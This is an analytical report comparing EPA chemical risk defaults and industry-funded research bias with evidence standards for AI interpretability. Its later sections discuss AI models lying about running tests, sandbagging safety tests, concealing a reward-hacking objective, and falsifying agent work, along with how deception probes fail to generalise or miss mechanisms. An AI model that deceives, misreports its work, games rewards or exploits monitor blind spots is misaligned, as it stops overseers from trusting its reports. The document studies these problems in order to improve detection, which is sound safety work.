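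The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed a more explicit standard, under which the EPA should replace a default only with an alternative that is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default. The same standard would apply to evidence that a chemical is more dangerous at low doses than the straight line predicts. In practice it mostly affects reassuring evidence, because the EPA chooses defaults that are more likely to overstate risk than to understate it. The National Research Council also discussed presenting several risk estimates side by side, which gives a promising mechanism some influence before the evidence for it is strong enough to displace the default.

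### Finkel and McClellan

In 1994, an earlier National Research Council committee agreed that the EPA should say clearly when it would depart from a default, partly to preserve the incentive to do research. Its members could not agree on the test for departing from one, so their report included two rival appendices.

In an appendix published by the National Academies, the risk analyst Adam Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism", meaning that regulators should choose scientifically plausible models that tend to protect the public when the science is uncertain. He accepted that any estimate can be too high or too low, but argued that it is prudent and scientifically justified to make reasonable attempts to err on the high side. He also rejected the idea that giving up this prudence would make an assessment free of values.

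Roger McClellan, who then ran the industry-funded CIIT, wanted regulators to use the science as fully as possible, which would mean judging competing models mainly by their plausibility. In a separate paper, he argued for research on the largest uncertainties in a risk assessment, so that specific knowledge could replace general defaults. His position at CIIT gave the institute's critics an obvious reason for suspicion, but it does not affect whether his argument is sound.

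The two approaches can give different results. Suppose scientists think there is a 70% chance that a chemical has a threshold and is harmless at the level people breathe, and a 30% chance that the straight line is right and the risk is 1 in 10,000. The more plausible model gives a risk of zero, but the average weighted by plausibility is 3 in 100,000, or 30 times the EPA's usual goal of one in a million. To bring the average down to that goal, the scientists would have to be 99% sure of the threshold.

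Finkel seems right that choosing the more likely model means choosing which errors to accept. A defender of McClellan could reply that the regulator should see both models and the weight given to each, and should apply caution openly in the decision rather than hide it in the estimate. This is a good reply, but the formaldehyde modellers had no data to justify any weights.

### Kidney tumours in male rats

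The EPA has accepted some mechanisms as grounds for lowering a risk estimate. The clearest case began when researchers found that unleaded petrol gave male rats kidney tumours. Toxicologists then worked out why females did not get them. Swenberg (1993), in *α2u-Globulin Nephropathy*, describes the process as among the best understood for chemicals that do not damage genes.

Male rats make large amounts of a small protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which passes from the blood into the kidney, where cells normally break it down. Some chemicals bind to the protein and make it harder to break down, so it builds up in the cells as droplets. The cells die, the tissue regrows, and after long exposure some rats develop tumours. People do not make an equivalent protein.

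In 1991 an EPA panel set three criteria for deciding that this process is at work, and a chemical has to meet all of them:

1. Treated male rats have more and larger protein droplets in the cells of their kidney tubules.
2. The protein in the droplets is alpha-2u-globulin.
3. The kidneys show other steps in the known sequence of damage, such as dying cells, debris in the tubules and regrowth.

The assessor then has to judge whether the process accounts for all of the kidney tumours or only some. Tests for mutation and results in female rats and in mice help with this judgement.

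Limonene, which gives oranges their smell, is a good example. In a two-year National Toxicology Program study, none of 50 untreated male rats developed kidney tubule tumours, compared with 8 of 50 at the lower dose and 11 of 50 at the higher dose. Female rats received four times as much but showed no such increase. Limonene met all three criteria because treated males had the droplets, the droplets contained alpha-2u-globulin, and the kidneys showed the expected damage and regrowth. Standard tests found no sign that it causes mutations.

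Daniel Dietrich and James Swenberg then tested whether the protein was necessary. They gave rats a known kidney carcinogen to initiate tumours, followed by limonene. The limonene increased tumour growth in ordinary males but not in males of a strain that lacks the protein. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between droplets and tumours, because it shows that limonene needs the protein to have its effect.

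The exception is narrow. In *Interpretation of male rat renal tubule tumors*, Rodgers and Baetcke (1993) stress that for most chemicals, including classic kidney carcinogens, rat tumours remain a sign of possible danger to people. If a chemical meets the criteria but also causes liver tumours, the EPA still has to assess the liver tumours. In *Hazard evaluation of chemicals that cause accumulation of alpha 2u-globulin*, Hard, Rodgers and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that studies of exposed people had not tested the hypothesis.

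Industry paid for a good deal of this work. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, sponsored the gasoline study, Swenberg did some of the early research at CIIT, and scientists at Procter & Gamble showed how limonene binds to the protein. But the government ran limonene's cancer test, and the EPA panel wrote the criteria.

The policy has lasted, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, recognises the same exception, although it too treats animal carcinogens as a risk to people by default. The details of the mechanism are less settled. Some toxicologists suggest the protein may matter because it carries the chemical into the kidney, in which case the chemical itself might harm a human kidney at a high enough dose. National Toxicology Program data also show at best weak links between early signs of protein damage and later tumours. The limonene experiment removes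 much of this doubt for limonene, but other chemicals need their own evidence.

### Chloroform

Chloroform forms in tap water when utilities add chlorine to kill microbes. It causes tumours in rodents, and in 1994 the EPA proposed a health goal of zero chloroform in drinking water because it had no evidence of a safe level. Such goals are not enforceable, but the EPA sets legal limits as close to them as is feasible.

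The International Life Sciences Institute, a nonprofit with substantial industry funding, organised an expert panel on chloroform under the EPA's auspices. The panel concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain dose range and unlikely to do so below it. The chemical appeared to act by killing cells and forcing the tissue to regrow, with no direct effect on DNA. By March 1998 the EPA had changed its mind and agreed with the panel, though it said that nobody had established the precise mechanism. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb) for cancer by allowing a 1,000-fold margin below the highest dose that looked safe in animals. It then proposed 300 ppb, because chloroform can damage the liver at lower doses.

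In December 1998 the EPA set the goal at zero anyway. It still considered the science well founded, but it wanted its Science Advisory Board to review the question before it changed a long-held policy. A legal deadline had left no time for that review. Chlorine and chemical manufacturers sued. They had money at stake because the EPA had used the no-safe-dose assumption to set clean-up targets for polluted sites as low as 6 ppb.

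The manufacturers won in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000). The D.C. Circuit held that the Safe Drinking Water Act required the EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science, and that the agency had openly overridden that science. The court did not accept waiting for the advisory board as an excuse, because later evidence might always contradict the evidence at hand. The EPA also argued that people might get less of their chloroform from water than it had assumed, which would lower the goal to 70 ppb. The court replied that this might justify a goal of 70 ppb but not zero.

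The court held the EPA only to a conclusion that the agency had already reached. It did not decide how strong mechanistic evidence has to be, and the manufacturers did not challenge the straight-line default. Companies did worse when they asked judges to overrule the agency's own reading of the science. The same court had earlier upheld zero goals for other carcinogens, finding that the EPA had not ignored evidence that low doses were less hazardous than people believed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*. It later rejected a claim that limits on radioactive substances in water rested on outdated science, according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing.

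CIIT scientists did much of the experimental work on how chloroform kills cells, so the industry had helped pay for evidence it then used in court. The conclusion has held up well. A draft report from the Science Advisory Board, released on the day of the oral argument, supported the threshold approach, and in 2006 the EPA set the goal at 70 ppb. Borgert describes chloroform as a prototype for mode-of-action arguments because its data are rich and consistent. It was also an easier case than formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. The public faced little added risk if the EPA was wrong, because the case left the legal limit on chloroform and related by-products unchanged.

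### When the regulator has to prove harm

For limonene and chloroform, the cautious assumption applied until someone produced evidence against it. American law can instead put the burden of proof on those who allege harm, and has recently moved in that direction.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, applies to all federal agencies. It says that government science should be, among other things, reproducible, open about uncertainty and free from conflicts of interest. These requirements would raise the standard for alarming and reassuring findings alike. But the order also restricts the use of highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions to cases where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. This restriction can lower risk estimates but not raise them, because a precautionary assumption is one that might overstate the risk.

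The D.C. Circuit went further in 2024, ruling that under the Toxic Substances Control Act the EPA needs substantial evidence even to order a company to test a chemical (Borst, 2024, *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*). That standard can be hard for the agency to meet, since it orders tests because evidence is missing.

In September 2026, a unanimous Fifth Circuit panel struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it (*East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*). The rule banned 40 uses and set strict exposure limits for the remaining 13. Its eight-hour limit was 2 ppm, compared with 25 ppm under the existing workplace standard. According to an account in National Law Review (2026), the court found that the EPA had based this limit on one flawed study and ignored contrary evidence. The judges also objected that the agency had assumed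 without evidence that workers wore no protective equipment.

The judges held that the Act's text does not authorise "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle", as quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. They also criticised the EPA for basing its 15-minute limit on a precursor to harm, measured in a study of twelve people, instead of on harm itself. The precursor is mechanistic evidence too, but here the regulator used it to justify caution, and the court found it insufficient.

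The ruling does not show that methylene chloride is safe. In 2020 the EPA found that 47 of 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk even if workers wore proper protection, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). The decision binds only the courts in the Fifth Circuit's region, though others may follow it. It will probably make company data more influential. According to National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision* (2026), the EPA now needs a robust justification to dismiss information in its record, and companies have more reason to submit their studies early.

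The same reassuring study can be held to very different standards, depending on who has the burden of proof. A chemical's maker needs strong evidence to overturn a regulator's cautious default, but if the regulator must prove harm first, the maker may need only enough evidence to raise doubts about the regulator's case.

### Restating the criteria for interpretability

Suppose an AI model tells a user that its code passed a test that the model never ran. The developer investigates and concludes that the model misread an old log file and was not lying. Most of the EPA's framework applies naturally to this conclusion.

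The researchers would have to name a mechanism specific enough to be proved wrong. They might claim, for example, that features representing a "passed" line in the old log led to the false statement. They would then have to show that this mechanism caused it. If they delete the line or suppress the features, the false statement should disappear, and if they suppress unrelated features by a similar amount, it should remain. Interpretability has an advantage over toxicology here, because researchers can run the same model on the same input thousands of times with one thing changed, whereas toxicologists need new rats each time and mostly can't do such experiments on people.

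Developers would also have to look for rival explanations as hard as they looked for the reassuring one. If a team spends three weeks investigating whether the model misread a log file and an afternoon searching for deception, finding no deception is weak evidence that there was none. Both explanations could also be true. The model could misread logs in easy tasks and lie when it is about to fail a hard one, much as a chemical can act in different ways at different doses.

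For AI, the EPA's test of human relevance would become a test of whether the mechanism carries over to real use. Researchers would have to find the mechanism in the version of the model that customers receive, while the model is using the tools and doing the long tasks that customers give it, and check again after any further training.

Dose is harder to translate to AI. A toxicologist can test doses from zero to lethal and check whether stones and tumours increase together. An AI researcher can increase the pressure in a prompt or steer a feature more strongly, but neither has a known relation to conditions in use. Without a scale that relates tests to use, researchers have no number to divide by 1,000 for a margin of safety like the one the EPA used for chloroform.

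AI developers also don't yet have a good equivalent of the argument used to clear limonene. Biologists knew which protein to look for, and they knew that people do not make it. Nobody knows all the ways a language model can represent deception. Toxicologists also had years to test the alpha-2u-globulin mechanism on one chemical after another before regulators relied on it. AI developers replace their models every few months, so outside researchers may have little time to test a reassuring mechanism before the model is out of date.

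## Do sponsored studies favour the sponsor?

Researchers who compared studies of medicines, chemicals and tobacco by funding source found that sponsored studies favoured the sponsor more often than other studies did. The size of this effect varies a great deal between fields.

### Drugs and medical devices

The broadest measurement comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), gathered 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The main results were as follows:

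| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would, which is a real but moderate difference. The result for harms is more relevant to AI, because a finding that clears an AI model is a finding about harm, but its confidence interval is so wide that the true effect could run in either direction.

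Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias. But it wouldn't explain rival companies' trials each favouring their own drug, since two drugs can't each be better than the other. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, with another drug. Lisa Bero, a researcher on conflicts of interest who worked on that study and on the Cochrane review, jokes in a lecture, *Taming the Beast*, that the better statin is whichever one the trial's funder makes.

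Cochrane's search ended in 2015, but the pattern has continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

### Bisphenol A and passive smoking

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, mimics the hormone oestrogen. The American Plastics Council, a trade group, paid for a Harvard report that reviewed 19 studies and found only weak evidence of effects at low doses. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, counted 115 animal studies. Significant effects were reported in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 funded by industry.

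If funding had no connection with results, the probability that all 11 industry studies would fall among the 21 that found nothing would be about one in two billion. But the count doesn't show which side was wrong. Frederick vom Saal was a party to the dispute, which his own mouse experiments had started. The count also treats any significant effect as evidence of harm, and a study that measures enough outcomes will usually find one. A later rebuttal, *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards of exposure*, objects that many of the alarming studies injected BPA or delivered it by implanted pump. People mostly swallow it, and the body then inactivates most of it before it can act.

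In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Bero (1998) checked 106 review articles for author ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. The article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

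Review authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other review authors to reach the industry's conclusion about passive smoking, while in drug and device studies the ratio was 1.34. One likely reason for the difference is that people writing reviews can decide which studies to believe, whereas a drug trial has a protocol and a regulator who will read the data. Barnes and Bero also chose a topic on which an industry was fighting hard, so their sevenfold figure probably overstates the effect in less contested fields. Interpretability has few standard protocols, so in this respect it is more like the reviews than the trials.

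### How the effect arises

A sponsor can influence a study at every stage, often without anyone falsifying anything.

A sponsor can first influence a study by choosing its question. Bero describes a study of the epilepsy drug gabapentin in which 700 doctors enrolled 2,100 patients, with doses up to twice the approved maximum and no control group. A study like this gets many doctors used to prescribing a drug, but it can't show whether the drug works.

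Many of the BPA studies that found no effect used one strain of rat. *Large effects from small exposures. II. The importance of positive controls* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) argues that this strain barely responds to any added oestrogen. The paper calls for each study to include a positive control, a group of animals given a drug known to have the effect. If that group shows no effect either, the test was not sensitive enough. Some studies had no such group, and in a few the group showed no response but the researchers misrepresented what this meant. The later rebuttal disputes the claim about the rats and cites several experts who found no strain to be highly resistant. A working positive control in each study would have avoided most of this argument.

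Researchers also make choices in the analysis that can favour the sponsor. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds helped design and carry out a study of second-hand smoke in 16 American cities. The researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* presents the same data differently and finds significant exposure at work.

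Some results never reach readers. Bero and colleagues compared 164 trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what journals later published. Within five years, 78% of the trials had been published. The papers left out 41 of the 179 main outcomes in the FDA files and added 15 that favoured the drug. But leaving out data doesn't always make a drug look better. When Bero and colleagues added unpublished FDA data to 41 published meta-analyses, the estimated benefit rose in 19, fell in 19 and stayed the same in three.

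Finally, financial ties may affect how results are interpreted. Bero reports on 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs. Those whose authors had financial ties to a single drug company were no more likely than others to have favourable results, but their odds of a favourable conclusion were about five times as high.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is particularly relevant because the reassuring interpretation was about mechanism. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) describes the case. A Merck-funded trial compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach problems but about five times the risk of a heart attack. The researchers suggested that naproxen protects the heart and that rofecoxib, which acts more selectively, merely lacks this effect. Eleven of the 13 principal authors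 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because another trial had shown that it raised the risk. An estimated 80 million people had taken it by then.

The heart attacks were in the published data, so checking the data's quality would not have caught the problem. Ordinary checks mostly cover how researchers ran a study: whether they assigned patients at random, kept them from knowing which treatment they got, and tracked dropouts. Sponsored trials do at least as well as others on these points, and are more often properly blinded. But these checks are little help in judging whether the question was worth asking, whether the comparison was fair, whether other trials went unpublished, or whether the conclusion follows from the results.

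*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticises the FDA for judging BPA safe mainly on the basis of a few industry-funded studies, which it relied on because they followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for procedure and record-keeping. A laboratory can follow such rules perfectly and still test a chemical on an animal that doesn't respond to it.

Readers often can't tell what part the sponsor played. Of the 95 statin trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role.

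### Should funding itself count as a bias?

Cochrane's reviewers grade each trial with a "risk of bias" tool that lists possible flaws. In 2013 Bero and the medical statistician Jonathan Sterne disagreed about whether the list should include funding.

Bero argued that funding should be on the list, because it fits the definition of a bias, there is good evidence of its effect, and the other items don't capture that effect. In her view, people who want to leave funding out assume that reviewers can identify every way a study might go wrong and measure each one perfectly. She added that funding could bias the evidence on a question even if industry had paid for all of it, and nobody could see the difference because there would be no independent studies to compare.

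Sterne agreed that industry funding causes serious problems but thought the bias rating of each trial was the wrong place to deal with them. Company trials tend to have skilled staff and detailed procedures, and he saw little evidence that they were more often flawed or fraudulent. He thought the trouble came mainly from missing studies, missing outcomes and badly chosen comparisons. If negative trials of the flu drug Tamiflu are missing, for example, it makes little sense to mark each published trial as biased, because the bias is in the average of the published trials. He wanted reviewers to display conflicts of interest prominently and to search especially hard for unreported results when a company with a stake had produced most of the evidence. He did not think the stake alone was enough reason to dismiss that evidence.

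Sterne and Bero disagreed mainly about what to do with the part of the funding effect that nobody has traced to a particular flaw. Sterne would keep looking for the flaw, while Bero would treat the funding as a warning in the meantime. Sterne's approach seems better when reviewers can get the protocol, the trial register and the regulator's files, because they can then often find out what went wrong. Without those records, a reviewer who follows Sterne's approach may find nothing to object to in a badly skewed set of studies.

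Cochrane has so far not included funding among the five kinds of bias its revised tool covers, according to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*. Reviewers can still test whether sponsored studies affect the results. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, included studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies, then repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. This test only works if enough independent studies remain.

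### Does this carry over to interpretability?

None of these comparisons covers AI, so they don't show whether interpretability findings favour the developer that paid for them. Testing that would require independent studies of the same models, and outsiders rarely have access to the activations of commercial ones. Comparing developers' and outsiders' tests of how models behave would be easier, since those tests only require prompting the model. But agreement on behaviour would not show that a developer had interpreted the model's internals fairly.

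*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges that there is also less evidence on laboratory science than on trials. In *Credibility of Scientists*, Sass (2006) cites a comparison of studies on whether pesticides cause mutations, which EPA scientists co-authored. The studies of the weedkiller atrazine that manufacturers had submitted to the agency were all negative, and the comparison reported a selection bias. Sass worked for an environmental advocacy group and was replying to two chemical industry employees, so her account is one side of an argument.

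Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which compared animal studies of whether statins reduce artery disease. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry money and 0.73 in studies with it. They suggest this may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if animal results are too hopeful. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached a conclusion favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without. The sample is small, and only three of the studies had industry funding alone.

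An AI developer is partly in the same position. It has good reason to find out privately whether its model deceives people, because customers may discover the deception later. That makes careful internal research likely, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced public account of the results.

Interpretability researchers make choices at each of the same stages:

| Stage | What the researchers choose | How the choice could make a model look safer |
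|---|---|---|
| Question | Which behaviours to explain | They look for innocent causes of alarming behaviour but never ask whether good behaviour has a bad cause |
| Test system | Model version, layer and dataset | They test for crude lies when the worry is about subtle ones |
| Analysis | The score at which a reply counts as suspicious | They raise it after seeing the scores |
| Publication | Which probes and experiments to write up | They leave out a probe's failure to detect a flaw planted on purpose |
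| Interpretation | What to call a feature | They label it "role-play" when "deception" fits the examples equally well |

Suppose a team's probe scores 5,000 replies, and 12 of them score above 0.90 but none above 0.95. If the team sets the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.90, it can truthfully report that the probe flagged nothing, rather than having 12 suspicious replies to read. There may be a good argument for either threshold, but it is much more convincing if the team made it before seeing the scores.

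Trying many versions of a test makes this worse. Suppose a model is deceptive, and a team tries 20 combinations of layer and dataset, each with a 30% chance of missing the deception. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one combination misses it is 1 − 0.7^20, or about 99.9%. Real combinations would tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. If the team published only a combination that missed the deception, a reviewer who reran it would get the same result and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

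Unpublished failures deserve particular attention. A null result usually disappoints a drug sponsor, but a search for deception that finds nothing is good news for the developer. The developer's awkward result is a probe that missed a lie the researchers knew was there. Bero could count missing drug outcomes because companies had to file their trials with the FDA. To count missing interpretability results, an outsider would need an equally complete list of what a developer had tried.

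Many interpretability researchers joined AI companies because they were worried about dangerous models, and some would probably be quicker to publish an alarming result than a reassuring one. This is a reason to expect a smaller funding effect than in tobacco research, but it isn't complete protection. Bero and a colleague reviewed 17 studies of researchers' attitudes and found that researchers recognised the general risks of financial conflicts but not the risks to themselves. Safety researchers may also believe that the world is better off if their own company stays ahead, which would give them an unselfish reason to welcome good news about its models.

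An AI developer's interest is less clear than a drug company's. A chemical maker gains almost nothing from evidence that its product causes cancer, but an AI developer that reports a disturbing finding may look honest, attract researchers who care about safety, and suggest to investors that its models are unusually capable. It may also favour regulation that its competitors would find harder to meet. So, unlike CIIT's discovery of cancer in rats, an alarming finding from an AI developer isn't automatically against the developer's interest. Independent researchers have incentives too, since a university group that finds deception in a famous model will get more attention than one that finds nothing.

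These incentives depend on timing. A paper about deception in an older model, with a fix already in place, may do a developer little harm and improve its reputation. The same finding a week before a major release could cost the developer a lot of money.

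## Is it harder to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent than present?

Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving people by confirming a single case. To show that it contains none, they have to rule out every such mechanism on every input, including kinds that nobody has thought of. They can check only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a claim of absence has to generalise from those to the rest.

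The difficulty also depends on how broad the claim is. "This model never deceives anyone" is an extremely broad claim of absence. "Suppressing these features did not change the model's answers to these 500 questions" is also a claim of absence, but a short experiment can settle it. Claims of presence can be broad too. One case of deception would not show that a model deceives people in most long tasks.

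### What a clean test result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one test result can move a reasonable person's opinion. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, which is one bit of evidence for danger, and a ratio of one half halves those odds, which is one bit of evidence for safety. The exculpatory ceiling is Kaur's term for the most evidence of safety that any single result could provide, and the incriminating ceiling is the equivalent for danger.

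Suppose a developer sends a model n harmful requests to find out whether it gives harmful replies at a worrying rate p or at only half that rate. If it gives none:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.375 bits of evidence against the worrying rate. This is the test's exculpatory ceiling, because no result could be more reassuring. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to 44%. A single harmful reply would instead give a ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits in favor of the worrying rate, and raise its probability from 50% to 61%. The incriminating ceiling is 520 bits, but the model would reach it only by giving a harmful reply to every prompt.

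The comparison changes with the harm rate:

| Worrying rate p | Clean result on 520 prompts | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safety | 2.77 bits towards safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safety | 0.88 bits towards safety |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits towards safety | 0.625 bits towards danger |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safety | 0.96 bits towards danger |

If the worrying rate is above about 0.13%, the clean result is stronger evidence than the single harmful reply. Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless, pointing out that at 1% the clean result is 1.4 times as strong. The comparison is a little misleading, though, because at 1% both results favour safety. A model with the worrying rate would give about five harmful replies in 520 and the better model two or three, so finding only one points to the better model. A single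 harmful reply is both alarming and weaker evidence than a clean result only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about harms common enough that a dangerous model would probably have shown some during testing. To cut the odds of danger tenfold, a developer needs 458 clean prompts if a dangerous model would show the harm on 1% of prompts, but 46,049 if it would do so on 0.01%. In practice the developer needs more, because many test prompts are variants of one another. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

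All of these figures compare two harm rates. If the question is whether a model can produce some harmful output at all, one reproducible case is much stronger evidence. If such a finding has a 1% chance of being false, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 100. But a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of answering all 520 without a harmful reply.

Improving a test helps more than making it bigger. In Kaur's hypothetical example, expert testers get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail to get it from a model, that one failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. If they succeed on 85% of safe models instead of 10%, they learn very little from a failure. To estimate their success rate on dangerous models, testers need a positive control like the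 ones in the BPA experiments, which here means a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

### Hit rates, false alarms and coverage

Kaur suggests calculating ceilings for interpretability as a next step but does not do so. A simple calculation needs only three numbers. A probe's hit rate is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe models it flags. Its coverage is the share of possible dangerous mechanisms it responds to, weighted toward the more likely ones.

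Take a probe with a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 1% and full coverage:

- A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.
- No flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10.

Both a flag and the absence of one would be very informative. An assessor who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous would raise that estimate to 91% after a flag and lower it to about 1% after no flag.

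Now suppose the probe responds to only half of the possible mechanisms. For the other half, it flags a dangerous model 1% of the time, the same rate as for a safe one. Its overall hit rate is then the average of 90% and 1%, or 45.5%. A flag now has a likelihood ratio of about 46, which still raises the assessor's estimate from 10% to 83%. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.55, which lowers the estimate only from 10% to 6%. Incomplete coverage therefore removes most of the reassurance that the absence of a flag would provide, while only slightly weakening the evidence from a flag.

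False alarms have the opposite effect, as the last row shows:

| Probe | Ratio after a flag | Ratio after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 1% false alarms, full coverage | 90 | 0.10 |
| The same probe with half coverage | 46 | 0.55 |
| 90% hits, 10% false alarms, full coverage | 9 | 0.11 |

Improving the probe on the mechanisms it already covers, or running it on a million more conversations, doesn't solve the coverage problem. Even if the probe caught every mechanism it covers, the ratio after no flag would be 0.5, because half of the dangerous models would still look exactly like safe ones. The ratio can't fall below the share of mechanisms that the probe misses altogether. A developer who wants a ratio of 0.1 therefore has to show at least 90% coverage, and a ratio of 0.01 requires at least 99%.

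Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could be dangerous, so nobody can calculate a real probe's coverage, but there are signs that it is often low. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that one probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of lies, which is worse than chance, while a probe matched to that type of deception had an AUROC of 0.697.

### Linear probes for deception

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published one of the best-known tests of deception probes. To train the probes, Apollo told a model to be either honest or deceptive, then inserted the same unfinished true statement as its reply. Because the reply is the same in both cases, any difference in the activations should come from the instruction. Apollo trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or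 deliberately doing badly on a safety test ("sandbagging"). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses Apollo's training method.

Apollo reported AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces these values from Apollo's released scores and then applies a similar method to five smaller models. Probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on other datasets, about chance level. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually rated the deceptive replies as more honest than the honest ones. The small models were only reading text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the result doesn't refute Apollo's. The probes may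 also have learned something about format, since the role-play examples were free dialogue and the sandbagging examples were multiple choice.

More varied training data seems to fix part of this problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the fragility of probes to narrow training data. After Kumar trained probes on a wider range of writing styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data.

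In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's output contradicts a fact given earlier in the text. They then tested their probe on a harder task, in which two model organisms both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other, but the text was the same, so nobody could tell which was lying by reading it. The probe detected 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 3%, which gives likelihood ratios of about 31 after a flag and 0.06 after no flag.

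This is the best evidence so far that a probe's failure to flag anything could meaningfully support a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are designed to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, not replies that mislead people with true statements.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but a poor hit rate in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified work by AI agents. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive runs with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, and only 19% at 1%. At the stricter setting, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.82, which makes it very weak evidence that a run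 is honest. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn but hits per run.

### Auditing games

An investigation of a real model would use several tools, not just probes. Researchers test whole investigations with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Researchers later gave the same task to automated auditors, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. This is encouraging evidence that auditors can detect a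 flaw that is present, but the exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly accused one.

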